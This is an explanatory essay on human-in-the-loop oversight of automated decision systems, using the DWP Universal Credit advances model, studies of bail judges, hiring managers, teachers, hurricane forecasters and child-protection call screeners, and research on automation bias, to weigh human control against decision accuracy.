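# Human-in-the-loop design for automated decision systems: keeping people in charge without making decisions worse

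## Where people sit in an automated decision, and what is asked of them

In an automated decision system, software makes a decision about a person or a process, or produces the recommendation on which the decision rests. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and welfare offices to sort claims. The software may be a machine-learning model, which infers its rules from past cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also counts systems that use fixed rules or ordinary programmed logic.

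Lawmakers and regulators often want a "human in the loop" of these systems, a person who must act before each decision takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some kind of human involvement or oversight. Such rules are meant to keep people in charge of the machine and to produce good decisions. Human-in-the-loop design tries to arrange people and software so that both goals are met, which is harder than just adding a person.

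### One request, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for an advance on it, and in 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent, so the department runs a model that assesses them before payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's official public record of the tool, describes most of the steps a request goes through.

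The claimant fills in a claim, and the Universal Credit system passes details of it to the model in real time. A person could review the claim at this stage. The department used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying any advance.

The model then uses patterns from the outcomes of earlier advances to turn the data into a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. Nobody intervenes in the individual case at this point, though people chose the data, the target and what to do with the score. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the system flags a claimant for staff review if their score passes a threshold. This flag is the closest the system comes to a recommendation. If neither the model nor any other fraud control flags the request, the system approves it automatically.

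A flagged request goes to a DWP employee, who reviews all the available information and approves or declines it. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in a control group of requests, so a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. DWP says there is "always a human intervention and decision". This is true of flagged requests, including every refusal that follows from a flag, but not of automatic approvals, which the system makes without a person.

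A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not settle the underlying claim. According to DWP, claimants can also appeal payment decisions "as standard", which adds another person at the end of the process but helps only claimants who know they can appeal. *You reap what you code* (2023), a report by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that design choices in the digital Universal Credit system keep claimants from understanding decisions and their right to appeal them.

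### In, on and over the loop

The employee who handles flagged requests is in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A compulsory signature passes this test even if the signatory never reads the file, so being in the loop doesn't show that the person thought about the decision.

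A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. For example, an official might watch automatic approvals on a screen, with the power to stop a payment before it goes out. Unless the official intervenes, the payments go out even if no one is looking.

People working over the loop set the system's goals and limits beforehand and review its results afterwards, but don't intervene in individual decisions. Examples are the DWP analysts who compare referral rates between groups of claimants and the managers who order the model's retraining. Baum and Laux class such work as two further kinds of on-the-loop control, "anticipatory" when people set limits in advance and "asynchronous" when they review periodically and adjust. A separate name is still useful because neither activity can help the claimant whose case is being decided now.

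Usage varies widely. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found publications that say "over the loop" where most say "on the loop". In 2019, an expert group of the European Commission coined or borrowed "human in command" for the broadest role, which includes deciding when and how to use a system. Anderson and Fort trace "human in the loop" to American naval research of the 1950s on missile fire control. The engineers treated the operator as a component and wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Monitoring for safety was a second, separable job. The phrase still covers both jobs, which causes much of the present confusion.

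One person can hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks but the driver can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity in advance. Organisations can also divide the positions among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where software marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist makes the diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits such decisions, and safety officers watch for a slow decline in the software's accuracy.

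### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale than in, on and over the loop. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about remotely controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery, where the operator hands some of the work to a computer. According to a later handbook on O'Reilly, they proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. The usual version has ten levels, ranging from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human.

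The middle of the scale matters most for oversight. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux point out that this small step changes the human's role from approving actions to stopping them. If the human is busy or absent, cases pile up at level 5 but all go through at level 6.

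Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by separating four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. In the Universal Credit case, software gathers and analyses the information used to flag requests. Selection is split between the system, which chooses approval for most requests, and a person, who gathers and analyses information afresh before deciding the flagged ones. They also warn that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. The official who once met every claimant now sees mostly suspected frauds, with some ordinary requests mixed in. This is a different job, and perhaps a worse way to learn what an honest claim looks like.

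The scale describes an arrangement better than it predicts how well the arrangement will work. Sheridan and Verplank never meant it as design guidance, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial processes, report that models of this kind have been of little use in predicting performance there. A manager who knows that a benefit office works at level 5 knows who must approve a decision, but not whether that approval does any good.

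### Why organisations took people out

The obvious reason is volume. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, DWP considers demanding evidence from everybody before paying, and rejects this as inefficient for the department and a burden on every honest claimant.

Another, older reason, which advocates of human control sometimes forget, is that people invented standard procedures precisely to minimise human intervention, as Innerarity points out in *El gobierno de los algoritmos*. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who described a "cult of impersonality" in which formal principles replace subjective interpretation and the rule of law replaces the power of persons. Max Weber, the sociologist of bureaucracy, had similarly praised efficiency and objectivity while warning of their limits. Claimants have good reason to prefer a rule if their rent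 would otherwise depend on which official opens the file. A standard procedure also protects the officials who have to decide.

Designers of early expert systems, such as the medical program MYCIN, shared this outlook. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) reports that they saw human intervention as inefficient or inconsistent, and that designers returned to human judgment only after a run of public failures, including racially skewed predictions of reoffending in American courts. The book calls it an apparent paradox that people are now being put into systems built to do without them. Automation never fully delivered the impersonality it promised, because algorithms often reproduce the prejudices in their data, as Innerarity also stresses. But a reviewer with real power to depart from the rule can also do so for bad reasons.

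### What "human sovereignty" can mean

The first demand is human sovereignty, which means that people must keep the authority to set a system's purpose and to change or stop it, and must remain answerable for its decisions. The second is system performance, which means that the people and the system together must do the task well, and that the people's involvement should not make the results worse. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the innovation lab of the French data-protection authority, treats the two together under the heading "Human sovereignty and shared decisions". Barot describes human oversight as one response to ethical concerns, meant both to preserve people's autonomy in deciding and to keep the decisions appropriate, and then shows that it can fail at either. Part of the problem is that "sovereignty" covers at least three different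 things.

Being in charge can mean having the power to decide a case. The DWP employee has that power over a flagged request. Bank staff in Germany formally had it when they handled loan applications with scores from the credit agency SCHUFA, but a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to a court finding quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023). Formal power is therefore different from effective control, in which the decision changes when the person has good reason to change it. The number of overrides doesn't show whether a reviewer has effective control, since a reviewer may always agree with the machine because it is always right. Assessing control requires looking at what the reviewer did in cases where the machine was wrong.

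Sovereignty can also mean the power to set and change the system's goals. Innerarity's example is the algorithm New York City used to assign pupils to schools. Such a system can favour families' own preferences or a balanced social mix, and calculation cannot settle which is better. He sees politics as choosing such goals and keeping them open to revision. The DWP employee can refuse an advance but cannot set or change the model's goals. The external advisory group at Ofqual, the English exams regulator, also lacked this kind of power in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted after Ofqual applied a standardising algorithm, and EDPS notes that the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

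Responsibility for the result may fall on someone with little of either power. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The crew had been using a new navigation system in a mode that, unknown to the captain, removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations by mistake. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequence. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. Barot concludes that the organisation using a system and its designer must share responsibility, partly because people given wider discretion otherwise face more personal risk for their decisions.

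These distinctions affect how much performance is worth giving up. Innerarity argues that democratic legitimacy comes from citizens' power to decide, not from the correctness of their decisions. This is a strong argument for control over goals but a weak one for letting a clerk misjudge a claim, since the clerk is applying the public's decision and the claimant did not consent to the mistake.

### What counts as performance

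Most discussions put accuracy first, and even accuracy is hard to measure. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample. This figure compares hit rates, meaning how often employees confirm fraud, between the requests the model picks and a control group. It relies on the employee's verdict being correct, and by itself it does not show how much fraud gets through in the automatic approvals. An error can also be either a fraud paid or an honest claimant refused, and the two are not equally serious.

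Speed also matters, because advances are for people who need money immediately. Honest requests that the model flagged took a median of one day longer than requests approved automatically. According to a letter from the department's top official, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 flagged requests that staff then rejected. The department says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud, but on these figures most of the fall must have come from other measures.

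Fairness belongs on the list as well. DWP found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to reject them once flagged. The model also flagged some age groups more often even though fewer frauds were confirmed among them. The department judged the concerns "minimal" and decided to retrain the model. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. A human reviewer can stop wrong refusals, but by then the people flagged have already faced extra delay and scrutiny.

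Some reasons for involving a person in an automated decision have nothing to do with performance. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles. A person may correct the machine or act as a backstop when it breaks down. A person may also be there to give reasons, respect the dignity of those affected, take the blame, serve as a token of human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help the public deal with the system. Policymakers rarely say which role they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the person has succeeded. A reviewer included to protect dignity may look like a failure in an accuracy audit.

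### The dilemma

Removing people from a decision can go very badly. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer took part. That is still a very high error rate, and the two figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reviewers contributed. Still, almost any attentive person would improve on a system that was wrong so often.

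As an invented example, suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer who always agrees with it leaves all 100 errors in place, while adding delay and the cost of a salary. A reviewer who overrides 100 cases at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and reverse 90 correct decisions, bringing the total to 180 errors. If all errors count equally, a reviewer improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides correct mistakes. This becomes harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

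So the demand for sovereignty encourages reviewers to use their power, but they fail the demand for performance if they use it in the wrong cases. Barot finds both failures in the research literature. Some people accept the system's suggestions blindly, which is called automation bias, and others reject them on principle. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", for the belief that adding a person to a machine will simply supply what the machine lacks. The result can instead combine human slowness and bias with the machine's rigidity.

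A reviewer who always agrees with the system may still be useful in one of the other roles, such as explaining a refusal to the claimant in person. But this reviewer doesn't protect against errors, and does harm if everyone else becomes less careful because they assume somebody is checking. The dilemma is most serious for people who decide single cases, because every override risks reversing a correct decision. People who set the threshold or order a retraining can change thousands of decisions without reconsidering any individual case, but their mistakes can also affect thousands.

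## When a human override makes decisions worse

In an override, a person replaces the machine's decision or recommendation with a different one. When the only possible answers are yes and no, every override either corrects a wrong decision or reverses a right one. The effect of overrides on accuracy therefore depends on how often the machine is right, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer reverses.

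### The arithmetic of an override

Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, so that it gets 1 − *a* wrong. A reviewer who corrects a share *c* of the errors adds *c*(1 − *a*) to accuracy. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions, accuracy falls by *fa*. The net change is

*c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*

which is positive only if *f* is below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 decisions it makes 50 errors, and a reviewer who catches half of them (*c* = 50%) corrects 25. If the reviewer also reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions (*f* = 4%), that adds 38 errors. The total rises from 50 to 63, and accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%. This happens even though most people would call this a good reviewer, because the machine makes nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one. Reversing even a small share of the correct ones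 can add more errors than the reviewer removes. The reviewer would break even at an *f* of about 2.6%.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected if *c* = 50% | Highest tolerable *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

The reviewer in the example improves decisions only if the machine is less than about 92.6% accurate, and makes them worse if it is more accurate than that. An organisation can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one by buying better software, even if the reviewer works exactly as before. At 99% accuracy, the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who finds half of them corrects five, so six wrong reversals would more than cancel the benefit.

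Better software may also lower *c*, if the errors that remain are hard cases that people get wrong too. But *c* won't necessarily fall, because some errors occur when the machine lacks a fact that a benefits clerk could learn by telephoning the claimant. Such information can raise *c* without raising *f*, whereas a clerk who rereads the same file can offer only a second opinion.

The formula counts all errors equally, but if the machine's mistakes are missed tumours and the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans, 25 corrections may well outweigh 38 new errors. With these numbers, the reviewer does more good than harm if a corrected error is more than about one and a half times as serious as an added one. The formula also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. A reviewer could raise overall accuracy while making most of the wrong reversals against one group, or could lower it slightly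 while removing a bias in the machine's mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the machine is equally accurate every day. Suppose a fault cuts its accuracy from 95% to 70%. In 1,000 cases, the same reviewer now corrects 150 errors and adds 28, a net gain of 122 correct decisions. Without the fault, the reviewer causes a net loss of 13 per 1,000. Review therefore improves decisions overall if faults affect more than about one case in ten. That would be a very unreliable machine, but the threshold is lower if the reviewer is more careful or the fault is worse.

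### Experiments with person, machine and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the machine did alone, and the two did together, which made it possible to look for complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone.

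On average, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect by convention. But the pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. The same experiments therefore support both the claim that AI improves people's decisions and the claim that people make the AI's decisions worse.

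The result depended most on whether the people or the machine performed better alone. When the people did, adding the machine improved on their performance by 0.46. When the machine did, the pair performed worse than the machine alone by 0.54. A simple average of the two would never beat the better one, so the gains must have another explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

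They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Since *a* was the same in both tasks, the difference in the pair's scores comes entirely from *c* and *f*. Out of every 1,000 bird pictures, the machine got 270 wrong and the pair got 100 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 170 of the machine's errors, or 63%. On the reviews, people must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers.

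The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers of automated decisions do, the pairs lost 0.27. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pairs gained 0.19, but this gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation, or the machine's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and machines beforehand. Their average gain was 0.22, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether sending people only some of the work would do better.

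The average is a limited guide because results differed enormously between experiments, and the chosen tasks may not resemble real workplaces. The baseline is also demanding, because it uses whichever of the person and the machine turned out better, while an organisation has to choose in advance. Publication bias is a less likely explanation for the average, since journals would presumably favour studies in which the combination succeeded. The experiments also predate the current generation of AI. As machines improve, giving a person the final say should lower accuracy on more tasks, unless the person has information that the machine lacks.

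### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Participants in an experiment often know only what the screen shows about a case. A manager who has interviewed an applicant knows more, which is the usual argument for letting managers overrule a test.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and part of that time went on paid training.

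The test itself helped, with workers hired after its introduction staying about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at 91,000 of these later hires, made by 445 managers, and counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. They adjusted the count for the number and ratings of the applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, workers' stays were 6–7% shorter when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

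This comparison between managers was not an experiment, and some apparent overrides may not have been overrides. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this problem is less likely. They also followed applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Among these applicants, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and the latter difference was statistically uncertain.

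The managers' exceptions made no clear difference in either direction to output per hour, which the firms recorded for about a quarter of the workers. So there was no clear sign that the managers were giving up longer service to get higher productivity. However, these were simple, solitary jobs, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. An interviewer's judgement could be worth more for complex work in a team.

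### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. They saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases, releasing 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

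Judging these overrides is hard because nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if the judge had followed a recommendation to release. But the court assigned cases to its 62 judges almost at random within a given shift. Among defendants below a given risk score, each judge therefore faced a similar mix but released a different share. The researchers traced how misconduct changed with the share released, and used this to estimate how much there would be if a judge released everyone below that score, as the algorithm would.

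They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both rank defendants perfectly. With the release rate fixed, any remaining difference in misconduct comes from who was released, and so from skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

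The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as many years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues find that the two groups differed in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

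The court can't reliably pick out the best judges and let only them override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with thousands of cases in all. Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't obviously help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, yet misconduct rates hardly changed.

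The strongest objection to the main result is that judges may care about things the measure leaves out, such as keeping a parent at home. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The law in this setting also allowed judges to pursue only one goal. In sentencing, where judges may pursue several, the same method would not show that an override was a mistake.

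### Teachers who correct a wrong grade

The share of errors a reviewer corrects can also depend on where the reviewer thinks the errors came from. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so a fair grade was 8, and in another only one was correct, so a fair grade was 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked what grade they would give.

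When the proposed grade was too harsh, such as a 5 for work that deserved an 8, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made the proposal, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened this gap by 22%, which left students worse off. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

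The researchers attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, for two reasons. The researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. The label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

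In terms of the formula, the AI label lowered *c* for one kind of error. The experiment could not measure *f*, because every proposed grade was wrong and the teachers had no correct grades to spoil. Teachers could also find the right grade unusually easily by counting the correct marks, so the remaining gap of well over a point under both labels is rather striking. Many teachers moved only part of the way from the proposed grade to the right one.

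### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new official forecast every six hours while a storm is active. Its specialists look at many computer models and then judge the storm's likely path and strength. Since 2025 these models have included one from Google DeepMind, which learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

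The specialists can see the model's prediction and depart from it, so the official forecast works much like an override. For storm tracks, these departures have made the forecast less accurate. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model beat the official track forecasts through 6 September 2026 across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most lead times in 2025. But the Center's Wallace Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, better than any individual model. This may be true over a longer record, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the official track forecast came second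 to DeepMind's in 2025.

On storm strength, however, the DeepMind model and the official forecast were about equally accurate in 2026, and the best guidance came from a tool that blends several models and corrects their biases. Track and strength forecasts also differed in which method did better for Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the DeepMind model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first sent the storm towards Louisiana. But the Center's blended forecast was better at predicting the storm's strength.

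Specialists also have to know which models to distrust. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple forecast based on past averages. Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. If so, forecasters have information the model lacks, which can justify an override, but so far it has not been enough to make their track forecasts as accurate as the AI's.

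People also add continuity. A model's predicted track can swing widely from one run to the next, but an official who has to order an evacuation can't reverse it every six hours. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest average track error, but its track jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with steadier timing.

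Continuity alone is arguably a weak reason to have specialists adjust every track, because software could smooth a model's successive forecasts without a person. But a specialist can try to tell a real change in the storm from a passing jump in the model, which simple smoothing can't do. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, also stresses the work of translating a forecast into the hazards people will face, but specialists can do that without adjusting the track.

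### Call screeners who caught a faulty score

The best argument for letting people override automated decisions comes from software that malfunctioned without anyone noticing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk was above a certain level, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

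The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports on which workers had discretion to see how experienced staff responded to errors nobody had warned them about.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, because after visiting the families, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

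The workers did take the software into account. After its introduction they investigated about the same share of reports as before, around 45%, but chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. The share of investigations that led to a new case for services rose from 18% to 21%. Judging by these figures, the workers had effective control, because they used the score where it was informative and caught some of its worst mistakes.

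The override formula gives a harsher result. If the correctly calculated label is treated as the right answer, the workers' overrides probably did more harm than good. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but also 34% of all labels. At those rates, corrections would outnumber wrong reversals only if more than about 40% of the labels were mistaken. The real share was probably much lower, because most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

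But this standard doesn't fit the worker's task, because overriding a correct score could still be the right decision. The score predicted whether a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call, whereas the worker had to decide whether this call needed an investigation now. That decision depended on what the caller said and whether the county had recently investigated the family. The bail study is easier to interpret because the algorithm and the judges were supposed to predict the same thing.

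Overrides may also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In the Allegheny data, they found no comparable difference by race or neighbourhood poverty in how workers treated high-risk cases.

The study can't show how the workers would have done against a properly working algorithm with no human review. Nobody knows what would have happened in most of the cases they declined to investigate, and the fault was often mild. The workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack: they could hear the allegations and open the original records, which still held a family's correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers leave open whether someone who started the job with the score in place would catch the same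 errors.

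## How reviewers come to follow the machine

Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, many reviewers have never done the job without a machine, and those who have can lose the habit of judging for themselves. They keep the formal power to overrule the machine but stop using it when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A related failing is complacency, in which a person stops checking the machine at all. Both can develop under ordinary working conditions, without anyone deciding to hand over control.

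### The answer arrives first

Reviewers usually see the machine's recommendation as soon as they open a file. They then ask whether anything is wrong with it, rather than what should happen in the case. The recommendation anchors their judgment, and they tend to notice the evidence that supports it. The DWP employee who reviews a flagged advance avoids this effect because they don't see a score.

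The effect can be very large. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment doesn't show how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

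### A heart-sound classifier that stops working

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of what looked like an AI system. Participants were told that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier validation.

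The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they got worse in steps. The system was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% of the time in the next three blocks of ten. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

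Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of them. Judging first did not help. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With only 24 people in each group, this gap doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but the researchers had predicted the opposite result.

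In the group that judged first, unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so the harm came after physicians saw the recommendation. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the machine replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Physicians in this group also lost confidence in their unaided answers, although those answers were not significantly less accurate, and this confidence fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

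Deferring to the machine can be reasonable for someone who believes such a figure. Suppose a listener is right 80% of the time and the machine 96%, and that their errors are independent. Only the listener is right in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of cases, and only the machine in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2%, so the machine is right in six disagreements out of seven. If the machine's accuracy has since fallen to 50%, the listener is right in four disagreements out of five. The listener would now do better to stick with their own answer, but can only discover this by noticing that the machine has changed.

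When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when they asked directly about changes in the system.

Besides deferring to the machine too often when it failed, the participants overruled it too often when it worked. In the first block the machine was right nine times out of ten and the participants scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers. The results did not depend on how experienced the participants were. The trial took place in a laboratory, where there was no patient to examine and the machine's accuracy collapsed far faster than it would in most real faults. In a clinic, other information might expose the fault, or a slower decline might hide it for longer.

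### Rare errors and fading attention

When a machine is usually right, a reviewer gets little practice at finding its mistakes. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a clerk who reads 40 files a day will see an error about once every two and a half days. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the consequences of this lack of practice in industrial plants that run automatically while an operator stands by.

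Bainbridge argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers don't know how to automate. One of these is watching for failures. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and they can surely sign a form just as inattentively.

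Even an alert operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check them. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator disagrees with the result, nobody has told them which decision should count.

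Automatic control can also hide the early signs of a fault by compensating for them, until the fault is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A statistical model that scores benefit claims usually does not fail obviously. If one of its data feeds breaks, it keeps producing scores that look like all the others.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

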